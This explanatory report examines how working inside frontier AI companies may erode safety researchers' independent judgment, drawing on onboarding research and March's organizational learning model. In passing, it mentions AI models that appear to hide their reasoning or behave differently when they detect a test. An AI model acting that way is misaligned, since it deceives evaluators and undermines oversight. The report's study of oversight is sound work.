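# Arrangements for keeping AI safety researchers' judgment independent when they work inside AI companies

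## How joining an AI company can change a safety researcher's judgment

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Many of them work for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, because these companies have both the models and the computing power to study them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. Part of a safety researcher's job there is to tell the employer whether its own work is safe. But people who join an organization tend to take on its beliefs and loyalties, and safety researchers are no exception. Several arrangements might limit this effect, including unusual ways of bringing in newcomers, posts shared with a university, evaluators who work inside the company for an outside body, and formal channels for dissent. Auditors, bank examiners and diplomats have worked under versions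 of some of these arrangements for decades.

### What safety researchers judge

A safety researcher may have to say whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether the company should release it at all. Measurements often don't settle these questions. Early in 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The company reasoned that if it could not, the risk from the model automating research was very low. Anthropic's models had already reached the ceiling of most of its tests for this. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

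Outsiders cannot repeat a survey like that, and they may never see the model in question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do this, only their employees and anyone they let in will be able to examine the most capable systems. The public would then depend entirely on what those people conclude and what they can say about it.

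The company has its own reasons to want independent judgment. A reviewer who always agrees with the project team tells it nothing new, and the company is harmed when their shared opinion turns out to be wrong. The company also gains little from assurances that nobody outside believes. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research on safety and ethics. One objected to the common assumption that AI companies must know what they are talking about because they employ the best scientists.

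### How organizations bring newcomers in

Onboarding is what an organization does to bring a new member into a role, from first-day orientation to the end of the first year or so. Organizational socialization is the broader process by which a newcomer learns the organization's skills, norms, values and beliefs. The standard account is Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (working paper 1977, final version 1979). Its definition, quoted in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* (Capitano, Mishra and colleagues, 2021), covers "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role". In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, Schein (1968) had already made values central and warned that members who conform too much endanger an organization, as do those who conform too little. A company can plan its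 onboarding, but much of the socialization happens unplanned, over lunch and in meetings, and continues after onboarding ends.

Van Maanen and Schein described onboarding along six dimensions. Newcomers may go through it together or alone, formally or informally, in a set order or none, and on a fixed or open timetable. An experienced member may guide them or they may have no predecessor to follow, and the organization may affirm the identity they arrive with or try to replace it. In 1986 the management scholar Gareth Jones grouped these dimensions into two approaches. Institutionalized onboarding is a formal, sequenced programme that newcomers go through together, usually with experienced members as guides. Individualized onboarding brings people in informally and one by one, with little fixed sequence and room for their own approach. At an AI company, the institutionalized version might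 be a monthly cohort that attends the same talks on the company's safety strategy. Under the individualized version, a researcher might start alone on a project and keep the research agenda she came with. Onboarding methods get attention partly because an employer can change them, whereas many traits of newcomers, as QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization* notes, may not be open to change.

Van Maanen and Schein also distinguished newcomers by how they come to treat their jobs. Someone with a custodial role orientation does the job as her predecessor did, without questioning its methods or purpose. Someone with an innovative role orientation changes how the job is done or what it is for. A safety evaluator with a custodial orientation would run the tests she inherited and report the scores without asking whether those tests detect the danger at all. Jones linked institutionalized onboarding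 to the custodial orientation. Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, found the same pattern among business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose onboarding was more institutionalized tried less to change their roles and changed them less, though they were also more committed and less inclined to quit. The data were self-reported and came from business graduates, not safety researchers. Role innovation is also an imperfect measure of independent judgment, since a researcher can rebuild every test her team runs and still share her employer's view of how dangerous the models are.

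### Three parts of independence

A researcher's independence has three parts: how she forms her beliefs, what she stands to gain or lose by them, and what she is allowed to say. She can lose her independence in any one of these and keep it in the others.

Joining a company can change what a researcher believes. A new member of a safety team might be alarmed by a test in which the model appears to hide its reasoning. Her colleagues have seen a dozen such results and regard them as noise. Some months later she does too, although nobody has bribed her or ordered her to. This is called cognitive capture, which means coming to see matters as the overseen organization does. Her new view may also be right, a difficulty discussed below. When colleagues form their views together, counting how many of them agree can mislead. If Anthropic's 16 survey respondents had picked up from one another a sense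 of what counts as real research ability, so that the errors of any two of them correlated at 0.3, their average would be about as reliable as that of three independent judges, since 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) is 2.9. The figure of 0.3 is invented, and nobody has published the real one.

The prospect of higher pay may affect a researcher's judgment even before they join a company. While applying for several safety jobs, including one at a frontier company, Jay Bailey promised several close people to donate all the extra pay the company job would bring over a less lucrative one. Bailey saw this as only a precaution, but the company job lost much of its appeal almost at once, before any offer had been made. This is one person's introspection, but Bailey had expected to resist the pull of money. Researchers have more at stake once they join. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*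 (2023), a review by a careers-advice organization, notes that pay packages will probably include a financial stake in the company and often reward people for staying. A safety team member who holds such a stake may have to recommend delaying a profitable launch.

A company can limit what researchers say without changing their beliefs or their finances. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a former OpenAI employee's account of a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers hesitated to start projects that they did not expect to get through review. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

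The arrangements variously address a researcher's beliefs, her stake in the company, and her ability to speak up. Individualized onboarding is meant to protect beliefs by reducing shared instruction, and rotation, which replaces an examiner after a fixed period, is meant to protect them by limiting exposure. A joint appointment (a university post and a company post held at once) and a secondment (a fixed-term placement by someone who keeps a post at home) mainly reduce the researcher's stake, because she has another place to work. They may also help protect her beliefs if she keeps talking to the people there. Embedded evaluators, who assess a company from the inside for an outside body, are paid from outside the company and negotiate in advance what they may publish, but they still spend their days among its staff. A cooling-off period, a required gap before an assessor can take a job with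 the company, addresses only the stake. Dissent channels let researchers raise disagreements, but they don't help when a researcher has come to agree with her employer.

### Telling capture from learning

Suppose a researcher who has spent a year at an AI company worries less about its models than her former university colleagues do. She may have adopted her coworkers' attitudes. She may have learned something true, for example that the company's secret safeguards work well. Or she may have been less worried from the start, while more worried people turned the job down or never applied. All of these produce the same gap between insiders and outsiders, so a survey that compares the two groups only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

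Selection is the easiest explanation to check. Someone would have to survey researchers about their beliefs before they join and again a year later, and do the same with people who declined offers. If the whole gap between the two groups is present at the start and does not grow, selection explains it. The first survey should come before researchers apply, given how early the prospect of the job began to affect Bailey.

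Learning and socialization are harder to distinguish, because both happen after joining and often in the same conversations. One approach is to compare employees with different levels of access. Transformer reports that some company employees have little more access to models than academics do. If these employees grow calmer as fast as colleagues who see everything, contact with other staff is a more likely cause than the evidence, although they will hear some of the evidence second-hand. Outsiders could also read the same internal documents as an insider. If the documents changed the insider's mind, they should change the outsiders' views by a similar amount.

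Another way to tell whether a researcher has learned something or only absorbed their colleagues' attitudes is to score their predictions. Before and after joining, the researcher gives probabilities for events with a date on them, such as whether someone will break a particular safeguard within three months of release. A researcher who has learned should become more accurate, not just more confident or more relaxed. The largest questions, about catastrophe, are not settled soon enough to be scored usefully, and skill at predicting smaller events may not carry over to them.

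In a survey described by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics who study AI sided with the public. Learning from inside information is a poor explanation for this gap, because whether companies should ask creators for permission is mostly a question of values, on which confidential test results have little bearing. Selection is still a good explanation, though the gap is only five percentage points.

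Researchers whose judgment has been captured may still be alarmed about AI. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alarmed by what he had seen in three years there. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that his colleagues understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. The writer Jasmine Sun formed a similar impression from long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier companies who, in Qureshi's summary, acknowledged the risks and kept building anyway. Such people would appear independent-minded on a questionnaire that covered only the likelihood of disaster. Whether they think their own company should carry on is more revealing, and it is also the question on which their employer has the most to lose from disagreement.

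### The dispute over working inside

Some critics think safety researchers should stay out of AI companies. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that working long hours among people on similar pay from the same for-profit company impairs a researcher's judgment about safety. Managers can also reassign her to work she didn't sign up for, and she must comply or lose her job. The post's only evidence for the effect of long hours is one safety researcher who offered to read Ellen's outline of the control problem, mentioned being low on energy, and never replied. This is weak evidence, because busy people in any field do the same.

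In the discussion under the post, a member of the 80,000 Hours staff disagreed, saying that a job at such a company can be the best step for some people, even outside safety roles. According to the organization's review, a researcher there may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators, and she works close to the people whose decisions she hopes to improve. But some of the people consulted for the review warned that colleagues might change a researcher's mind for reasons she would not endorse. 80,000 Hours considers a complete reversal of views unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously, but still tells readers to weigh the danger. It adds that high pay keeps some people in their jobs longer than they think they should stay.

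Another defender in the same discussion argued that because beliefs inside an organization converge, worried people should join so that the organization converges on worry. Both camps accept that colleagues influence each other, but they disagree about who influences whom. The difference in numbers favours the critics' view, since a newcomer hears the views of several hundred colleagues and adds only one to those they already hear. A senior hire or a large group of like-minded recruits might have more influence.

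Access is a strong argument for doing safety research inside an AI company. It is a weaker argument for trusting an insider's verdict on whether a model is safe, because better evidence does not help much if the person weighing it is biased. A company could accept both points by letting its own staff do the research and having people with less at stake judge the results. Those people would need some distance from the rest of the safety field as well as from the company. Transformer describes a field in which researchers at nonprofits and at AI companies share friends, partners and former workplaces, and in which groupthink can be mistaken for truth.

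### Evidence on belief change among company staff

There is almost no direct evidence on this question. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed safety researchers from before they joined an AI company into their time there. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is the closest in subject. It surveyed 111 AI experts, grouped as safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, and tested how exposure to safety arguments shifted their views. But exposure to an argument during a questionnaire is very different from a year's employment. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that figure covers researchers in general. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for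 AI employees, has run an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier companies and plans to publish a report. The survey asks about awareness of problems, barriers to raising them and the channels available, so the answers will show more about whether staff can speak up than about what they believe.

The rest of the evidence is testimony, and a fair amount of it suggests that insiders do not simply stop worrying. Mills's sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely, and some employees thought their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back even to its own detriment. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*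 reports that Richard Ngo, who had been at OpenAI since 2021, wrote on resigning that events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

None of this evidence shows how often joining a company changes a researcher's judgment. People who have come to share their employer's outlook do not write resignation letters, and a reporter looking into safety fears will mostly hear from those who have them. Resignations also affect the average view inside the company. When an alarmed employee leaves, the remaining staff are on average a little less alarmed, even if nobody has changed their mind. But at least one senior insider has remained alarmed and free to say so. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning while leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

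## What standardized onboarding gives: adjustment, retention and trust

Many large technology companies put their newcomers through a common programme. Chen and colleagues cite Google's Noogler programme and Meta's bootcamp as examples of how companies help new hires meet existing staff. An AI company that wanted its safety researchers to keep their own views might excuse them from such a programme or give them a reduced version. Without the full benefits of common onboarding, those researchers might take longer to adjust and might leave sooner, and their colleagues might tell them less.

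### Adjustment

Studies of newcomers usually measure adjustment by role clarity, task mastery and social acceptance. Role clarity means knowing what the job consists of and what other people expect. A new safety evaluator has it when she knows which launch decisions depend on her tests. Task mastery means having the skills for the job and feeling confident in them. She has it when she can run those tests on the company's computers without help. Social acceptance means feeling that colleagues treat you as one of the group. She has it when engineers start inviting her to the meetings where they discuss what went wrong.

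QIC-WD also counts understanding the organization's culture, including its goals, values and norms, as part of adjustment. A researcher can understand why her employer thinks it must build ever more capable models and still disagree. The three usual measures don't record whether newcomers have moved from understanding to agreement, so they cannot show how much independence newcomers lose for a given amount of adjustment.

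The most comprehensive recent evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, which reviewed 256 studies and pooled results from 183 samples. Newcomers who reported more institutionalized onboarding also reported more role clarity (a correlation of 0.40, from 18 samples and 4,502 people), more social acceptance (0.26, from 13 samples and 3,714 people) and more task mastery (0.24, from 10 samples and 2,786 people). If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.40 means that someone whose onboarding was more institutionalized than average has about a 63% chance of above-average role clarity, compared with 37% for someone whose onboarding was less institutionalized than average. For task mastery, the figures are 58% and 42%.

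Two meta-analyses from 2007 had already linked institutionalized onboarding to better adjustment. Bauer's group covered 70 studies, and Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina covered 30 articles on onboarding methods. The newer work also accounts for newcomers' personalities and the support they get from mentors and other colleagues. With these included, institutionalized onboarding still has a link of 0.30 with role clarity, but only 0.15 with task mastery and 0.11 with social acceptance. Mentoring and support have a stronger link with social acceptance, at 0.27. If a company drops its cohort programme but gives each newcomer an attentive mentor, newcomers may therefore be accepted almost as well.

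It also matters which part of the programme the company drops. Bauer and colleagues divide institutionalized onboarding into three parts and report how strongly each correlates with adjustment. They also include perceived fit, a newcomer's sense of suiting the job and the organization.

| Part of institutionalized onboarding | Role clarity | Social acceptance | Task mastery | Perceived fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
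| Newcomers learn together, away from the job | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Training follows a set order and timetable | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Experienced colleagues guide newcomers, and the organization affirms their identity | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Group instruction has the weakest links with every outcome except social acceptance. At an AI company, newcomers would also hear the official account of why the company does what it does there, so it looks like the part that could be cut with the least harm. Cutting it may reduce social acceptance more in some countries than in others. Group instruction and social acceptance correlate at 0.35 in individualistic countries such as the United States and Australia, compared with 0.13 in more collectivist and hierarchical countries such as China and Japan.

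Guidance and affirmation have the strongest links, and they probably affect independence in opposite directions. A colleague who shows a newcomer how to reserve computing time will also show her, over the following months, which alarming test results the team ignores. Affirmation should help a researcher keep the outlook she arrived with. But the standard scoring counts affirmation as part of institutionalized onboarding, so a company that did the opposite of everything institutionalized would lose it.

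Some help for newcomers passes on almost none of the company's beliefs. Bauer's group found in 2021 that meeting their manager on the first day and having a workstation ready mattered to newcomers' adjustment. Role clarity may even protect independence. A researcher who doesn't know whether she is allowed to delay a launch, or whom to tell if she wants to, will probably not try.

The correlations may exaggerate what onboarding does because of how researchers measure it. The most widely used questionnaire, which Gareth Jones published in 1986, asks newcomers about their impressions rather than what the company did. One item reads "Other newcomers have been instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements". People who agree will naturally also say that they understand their job requirements, so part of the correlation with role clarity may come from asking nearly the same question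 twice. Only 40% of the studies had data from anyone besides the newcomers. Many also surveyed just one person per organization, so they can't distinguish a helpful company from an employee who finds most places helpful. The highest figure in the table, 0.47, comes from studies that measured onboarding and fit less than a week apart on average, so a good mood could have raised both scores.

### Retention

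Newcomers who have adjusted well are less likely to say they want to quit. Bauer and colleagues report correlations with intention to quit of −0.27 for social acceptance, −0.25 for role clarity and −0.14 for task mastery. The correlations with actually leaving are smaller, at −0.12, −0.09 and −0.10, as one would expect. Leaving also depends on outside offers, visas and family, and an unhappy week can affect a person's questionnaire answers about both adjustment and quitting.

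The evidence on actual leaving is also much thinner. The figure linking social acceptance to intention to quit comes from 28 samples and about 7,000 people, while the figure for actual leaving comes from five samples and about 1,400 people. One more study that found no relationship would reduce the figure for actual leaving to what the authors classify as a small effect.

Onboarding seems to keep people partly by tying them to the organization. In a 2006 study, David Allen found that newcomers' turnover was related to how embedded they had become, meaning how strongly they were held in place by their ties to colleagues, their sense of fit and what they would give up by leaving. Allen and Shanock (2012) followed more than 500 employees through their first year and found that onboarding methods influenced how embedded the newcomers became and how supported they felt by the organization. Both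 were related to their commitment and to whether they left by choice.

An embedded safety researcher has more at stake than her pay and shares, because a recommendation that makes her unwelcome could also mean losing friends and a half-finished project. Perceived fit, which has the strongest correlations with both intention to quit (−0.31) and actual leaving (−0.16), can also compromise her independence. A researcher can come to fit in by learning how the company works or by adopting its outlook. If she adopts its outlook, the company loses the independent judgment it hired her for, even though she stays.

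Bauer and colleagues don't report a correlation between the type of onboarding and actual leaving, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. In their combined model, institutionalized onboarding has a total link of about −0.22 with intention to quit, of which −0.18 is direct and −0.04 runs through better adjustment. For social acceptance, the correlation with leaving is a little under half the correlation with intention to quit. If the same ratio holds for onboarding, its correlation with leaving is about −0.10.

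Suppose that half of all newcomers get each type of onboarding and that a third of all newcomers leave within a year, which is close to a pre-pandemic estimate for new hires in general. The gap between the two leaving rates is 2 × 0.10 × √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 9 percentage points. After a year, 71 of 100 newcomers with institutionalized onboarding would remain, compared with 62 of 100 with individualized onboarding. A safety team that hired twenty people would lose about two more of them in the first year if it used individualized onboarding.

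This calculation assumes that the onboarding causes the difference, and it divides onboarding into two distinct types, although the studies scored it on a sliding scale. The result also depends on how many newcomers leave overall. At a company that loses only 10 in 100 newcomers a year, the same correlation would mean that 93 in 100 stay under institutionalized onboarding and 87 in 100 under individualized onboarding.

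Field experiments are better evidence of what onboarding causes. A 2024 analysis pooled 83 of them, from workplaces, higher education and military services, and found that the odds of staying were 1.46 times as high for newcomers who took part in a programme as for those in a control group. If 62 in 100 would have stayed without the programme, about 70 would stay with it, which is close to the estimate above. These experiments measure the benefit of having a programme, but an AI company choosing between two types of onboarding would have one either way. The benefit was larger when programmes taught effective ways of working, encouraged newcomers to take the initiative and helped them make connections, none of which requires newcomers to agree with their employer. In a field experiment at an Indian outsourcing company, more newcomers stayed after an organized group induction that stressed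 their own identities and strengths than after one that stressed pride in the company.

Poor onboarding could even make a team more uniform, if the researchers who disagree most with the company settle in least and leave. The meta-analysis doesn't show who leaves, so this is a guess, but a company that loosened its onboarding to protect dissent would want to check whether it was happening.

### Trust between colleagues

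A safety researcher relies on people telling her things they could easily keep to themselves. An engineer might notice that someone switched off a filter for part of a training run, or that questions from a safety test leaked into the training data. These facts might not appear in any document she reads. If he tells her, he risks a delayed launch, more work for his team and perhaps some blame. He is more likely to tell her if he trusts her.

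Van der Werff and Buckley (2017), in *Getting to know you*, treat trust as a willingness to rely on colleagues' work and to disclose information to them. Their disclosure questions include whether people would discuss work problems that others could use against them, which is close to the engineer's situation. Drawing on earlier theory, they argue that people who barely know a colleague rely on general cues, such as the colleague's job, the rules of the workplace and whether they belong to the same group. Shared membership can stand in for personal knowledge because people expect members of their group to share their norms. Van der Werff and Buckley expect people to rely more on a colleague's competence, goodwill and integrity as they get to know her.

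On this account, an engineer might confide in a researcher from his own cohort before he knows much about her. A researcher who skipped the common programme would have to earn trust one person at a time. She could do so without sharing the engineers' opinions, by understanding their work and handling what they tell her fairly. But that takes time, and she might miss problems in the months before a launch.

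Van der Werff and Buckley studied how trust grew among 193 graduate trainees at the Irish practice of one of the Big Four accountancy firms. All the trainees started on the same day and went through a formal programme in groups of up to 30. They filled in questionnaires in weeks 1, 4, 10 and 12. Over that period they became more willing to rely on and confide in the others in their group, though not at a steady rate. Trainees who were generally inclined to trust people started out more trusting, but their trust did not grow faster.

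Nearly everyone invited took part, and the study surveyed trainees more than once, so it can show change over time. But every trainee went through the same kind of onboarding, so the study cannot show that trust would have grown more slowly without it. Twelve weeks of working side by side might have built the same trust. The trainees also reported what they were willing to do, not what they did. And they were rating fellow newcomers, whereas a safety researcher needs the trust of engineers who may have been at the company for years.

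There is much less research on how established staff treat newcomers, and Bauer and colleagues say much remains to be learned about when and why they give or withhold support. One study they cite found that newcomers at the centre of a network of peers got more help than those at its edge. They also report that newcomers whose coworkers or managers undermined them felt less accepted (a correlation of −0.42, from five samples) and less able to do their jobs (−0.50, from only two). A company that introduces a researcher as the person who will check up on everyone, and does nothing else to help her settle in, could make her colleagues more likely to undermine her.

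Trust can also make it harder for a researcher to report what she learns. If an engineer tells her about a problem over lunch, she may feel that she owes him silence, or at least a gentle write-up. A colleague without those ties could report the problem more easily, but might never have heard about it. Research on newcomers' trust measures whether people share information, but not what the listener does with it.

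### Whether experienced researchers benefit as much

Most of this evidence comes from people early in their careers. In the samples that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, participants were 28 years old on average, and most had a degree. About 40% of the studies took place in business settings such as finance and banking, and 12% covered engineers, IT staff and other high-tech workers. A safety researcher straight from a doctorate resembles these participants more closely than one who has run her own laboratory for ten years.

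The same meta-analysis found almost no correlation between newcomers' previous work experience and how well they adjusted. Experienced people adjust about as well as other newcomers, but they might do so with less help, so the finding does not settle whether they need common onboarding. Testing this would require comparing the effect of onboarding on newcomers with long and short careers. Peltokorpi, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *The interactive effects of socialization tactics and work locus of control*, examined who benefits most from each type of onboarding, but the trait they studied was how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them at work, not experience.

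Self-directed people may lose less under individualized onboarding. The business graduates whom Ashforth and Saks studied rated their own performance higher when their onboarding was more individualized, but they also reported more stress symptoms and more conflict between the demands of their roles. Self-ratings are weak evidence of performance, and a graduate left to define her own job may be grading herself against her own definition. Still, a senior researcher who arrives with a research agenda is better equipped to define her own job than a graduate in a first job.

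But she may need longer to settle in. Capitano and colleagues asked experts in 35 occupations how long newcomers take to adjust. Adjustment took longer in more complex occupations, and newcomers took longer to understand their role where work was unstructured and they had more autonomy. Safety research has all these features. The studies in the meta-analysis followed newcomers for a little under six months on average, and other research found that job satisfaction peaks about three months after people start. Results from this period may therefore miss the later stages of a researcher's adjustment and any later decline in satisfaction.

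An experienced researcher already knows how to design an experiment, so standardized onboarding probably adds little to her confidence in designing one. But she doesn't yet know who can stop a launch at her new company, or which engineer will admit that a test is broken. If she loses anything by skipping onboarding, it is most likely this local knowledge.

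## A model of how fast newcomers should adopt their organization's beliefs

A company that excuses its safety researchers from common onboarding may see slower adjustment and higher turnover, but it may also end up knowing more. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization whose members gradually adopt its beliefs while it gradually adopts theirs. The organization ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly, because it could learn only from people who disagreed with it.

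### How the model works

In the model, reality consists of m yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. The organization has an official view of these facts, which March calls the organizational code. The code represents everything an organization holds to be true in its rules, procedures and norms. At an AI company, it would include the written safety policy and unwritten assumptions, such as how much the staff trust their own tests.

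Each of the n members has their own beliefs about the same facts. On any fact, a member or the code can be right, wrong or neutral. The code starts out neutral on every fact. Members start with random beliefs, so on average each member is right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and neutral on the rest.

In every period, members learn from the code and the code learns from members. If the code has an opinion on a fact and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's opinion with probability p1. This is the socialization rate. Meanwhile, the organization picks out the members who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code on some fact, the code switches to their view with probability

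1 − (1 − p2)^k

where p2 is the rate at which the code learns, and k is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code on that fact minus the number who agree. With p2 at 0.5, a single dissenter in the group has a 50% chance of changing the code in a given period. Three dissenters with nobody against them have an 87.5% chance.

Members don't influence one another directly, and nobody in the model observes reality. The organization's code improves only by copying the better-informed members, while the members copy the code. Both copy errors too. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on every fact, and learning stops whether or not the shared beliefs are correct. March used 30 facts and 50 members and averaged 80 runs for each setting.

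### A worked example

Suppose that five claims about a new AI model are all true. The fifth is that the model behaves better when it detects a test. The company's code is right about three of the claims, and four employees hold these beliefs:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Code | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
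| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Dana | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 |

Only Dana's beliefs are more accurate than the code's, so the code can learn only from her, and only claim 5. If p2 is 0.5, the code has a 50% chance of adopting her view in the first period, and once it does, everyone else will eventually adopt it too.

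If socialization is fast, with p1 at 0.9, Dana has a 90% chance of giving up her belief in that same period. The chance that she gives it up and the code has not yet adopted it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The company then loses the belief for good, because nobody else held it. There is a 5% chance that neither changes and the next period starts the same way. Over all periods, the truth about claim 5 survives in 53% of cases (0.5 / 0.95).

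If socialization is slow, with p1 at 0.1, the chance of losing the belief in the first period is only 5%. There is a 45% chance that nothing changes and the code has another chance to learn the belief. The true belief survives in 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%, of cases. The company cannot learn claim 4 at either speed, because nobody there believes it.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, derived the general formula for a version of the model with a single fact. If one member is right and the code is wrong, the chance that the truth survives is

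p2 / (p1 + p2 − p1 × p2)

The number of colleagues who are wrong makes no difference, because colleagues in this model put no pressure on each other.

Dana was an easy case because she was right about everything the code was right about. Suppose instead that she starts out wrong about claim 1. She and the code are then each right about three claims, so her beliefs don't influence the code. They will influence it only if she first adopts the code's belief about claim 1 while keeping her own about claim 5. The chance of this is (1 − p1) / (2 − p1), which is 9% under fast socialization and 47% under slow. Multiplying this by the survival rates above gives the chance that the truth about claim 5 reaches the code, which is about 5% under fast socialization and 43% under slow. Slow socialization therefore matters most for a newcomer who is right about something important and wrong about other things,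 which probably describes most newcomers.

### Slow learners, mixed groups and turnover

March's full simulation shows the same pattern. Once beliefs had settled, the organization had more knowledge when the socialization rate was lower, and it had the most when members learned slowly and the code learned quickly. When members learned quickly, however, the organization ended up with more knowledge if the code learned slowly. A fast code probably adopts the early majority's errors, and fast members then copy them before anyone can correct them.

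Only some members need to learn slowly. March compared organizations whose members all learned at the same rate with organizations that mixed fast learners (p1 of 0.9) and slow learners (p1 of 0.1). At the same average rate, the mixed organizations ended up knowing more. To see why in Jo's version, suppose two members know a fact that the code has wrong, and p2 is 0.5. If both learn from the code at a rate of 0.5, the chance that both give up the fact in the same period is 0.25, and the truth survives in 76% of cases. If one learns at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, that chance falls to 0.09, and the truth survives in 91% of cases. On this logic, an AI company could put most of its staff through a common programme and let only its safety researchers adopt the company's views slowly.

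Slow learners would benefit little from learning slowly. The code is usually closer to the truth than the average member's beliefs, so a member who adopts it quickly usually becomes better informed. After 20 periods, the fast learners in March's mixed organizations knew more than the slow ones, although the slow ones had supplied most of the corrections. March saw no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly when others are learning fast. An organization that wants slow learners may therefore have to arrange for some members to learn slowly.

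Replacing people can also bring in disagreement. In another set of runs, each member had a probability p3 of leaving in every period, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaced anyone who left. Turnover lowered members' average knowledge, because newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. But when socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few newcomers were right where the code was wrong. When socialization was slow, members already disagreed enough, and turnover made the code worse.

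Turnover matters more when the facts change, as facts about AI models do with every new release. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone agreed by then and nobody was left to correct the code when it went out of date. Replacing 10% of members per period kept it moderately accurate.

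The faster reality changes, the more turnover an organization needs. In Jo's solution for the smallest possible organization, with one member, one fact and both learning rates at 0.5, the optimal chance of replacing the member each period is about 14% if the fact has a 1% chance of reversing, and about 26% if it has a 5% chance. A period has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted into a yearly rate for a real company.

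The model assumes that newcomers' beliefs are random. March noted that turnover would help much less if the organization hired people whose beliefs already resembled the code. An AI company that recruits from the close-knit field Transformer described may have high turnover and still bring in little disagreement.

### Learning from colleagues and in separate groups

March's model leaves out learning from colleagues, though people learn at least as much from those around them as from official doctrine. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from each other and placed them at varying distances from one another. They also added tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only in person. A safety researcher's sense that a test result looks too clean might be an example. Learning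 from distant colleagues can help an organization, but they found it redundant when the code already carried knowledge between distant people. The code can't replace personal contact for passing on tacit knowledge, so a researcher who works apart from her colleagues may miss it altogether.

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*. Their organization had 280 members with beliefs about 100 facts, and each member started with links to six others in a small group. In every period, members identified which of their contacts were doing better than they were and, on each fact, adopted the majority view of those contacts with a probability of 0.3. Fang, Lee and Schilling then varied the share of links that ran between groups.

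Groups with almost no outside links learned slowest and ended up knowing least. When all the links were random, the groups effectively dissolved, and members learned quickly but soon came to think alike. Members knew most in the long run when about 10% of links crossed between groups, or fewer than one outside contact per person. The groups could then develop different ideas, and the better ones still spread. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, the version published in 2010, reports that moderate linking did best across a wide range of problem complexity, environmental change and staff turnover.

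For an AI company, this favours a safety team that works mostly among its own members, with a few regular contacts in the teams that train and release models, over a fully isolated one. It also weakens the case for relying on slow onboarding alone, because a newcomer who skips the official programme but spends all day with the same close colleagues can adopt their views just as fast.

### Replications and reversals

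March's article describes the simulation too loosely for others to rebuild it easily. Chanda (2021) reports in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* that an attempt with Kent Miller to rebuild it from the text alone failed to reproduce the published graphs. March then gave them the original program, which contained three features that the article either omitted or contradicted. When Chanda and Miller removed these features, March's findings became stronger. Anyone can now run the model with Mitomi's *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*.

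Slower socialization is better only up to a point. March did not simulate the two ends of the range of socialization rates. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015) simulated them in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)* and found that average knowledge peaks at a particular rate. This makes sense because members who never learn from the code stay right about only a third of the facts, however good the code becomes.

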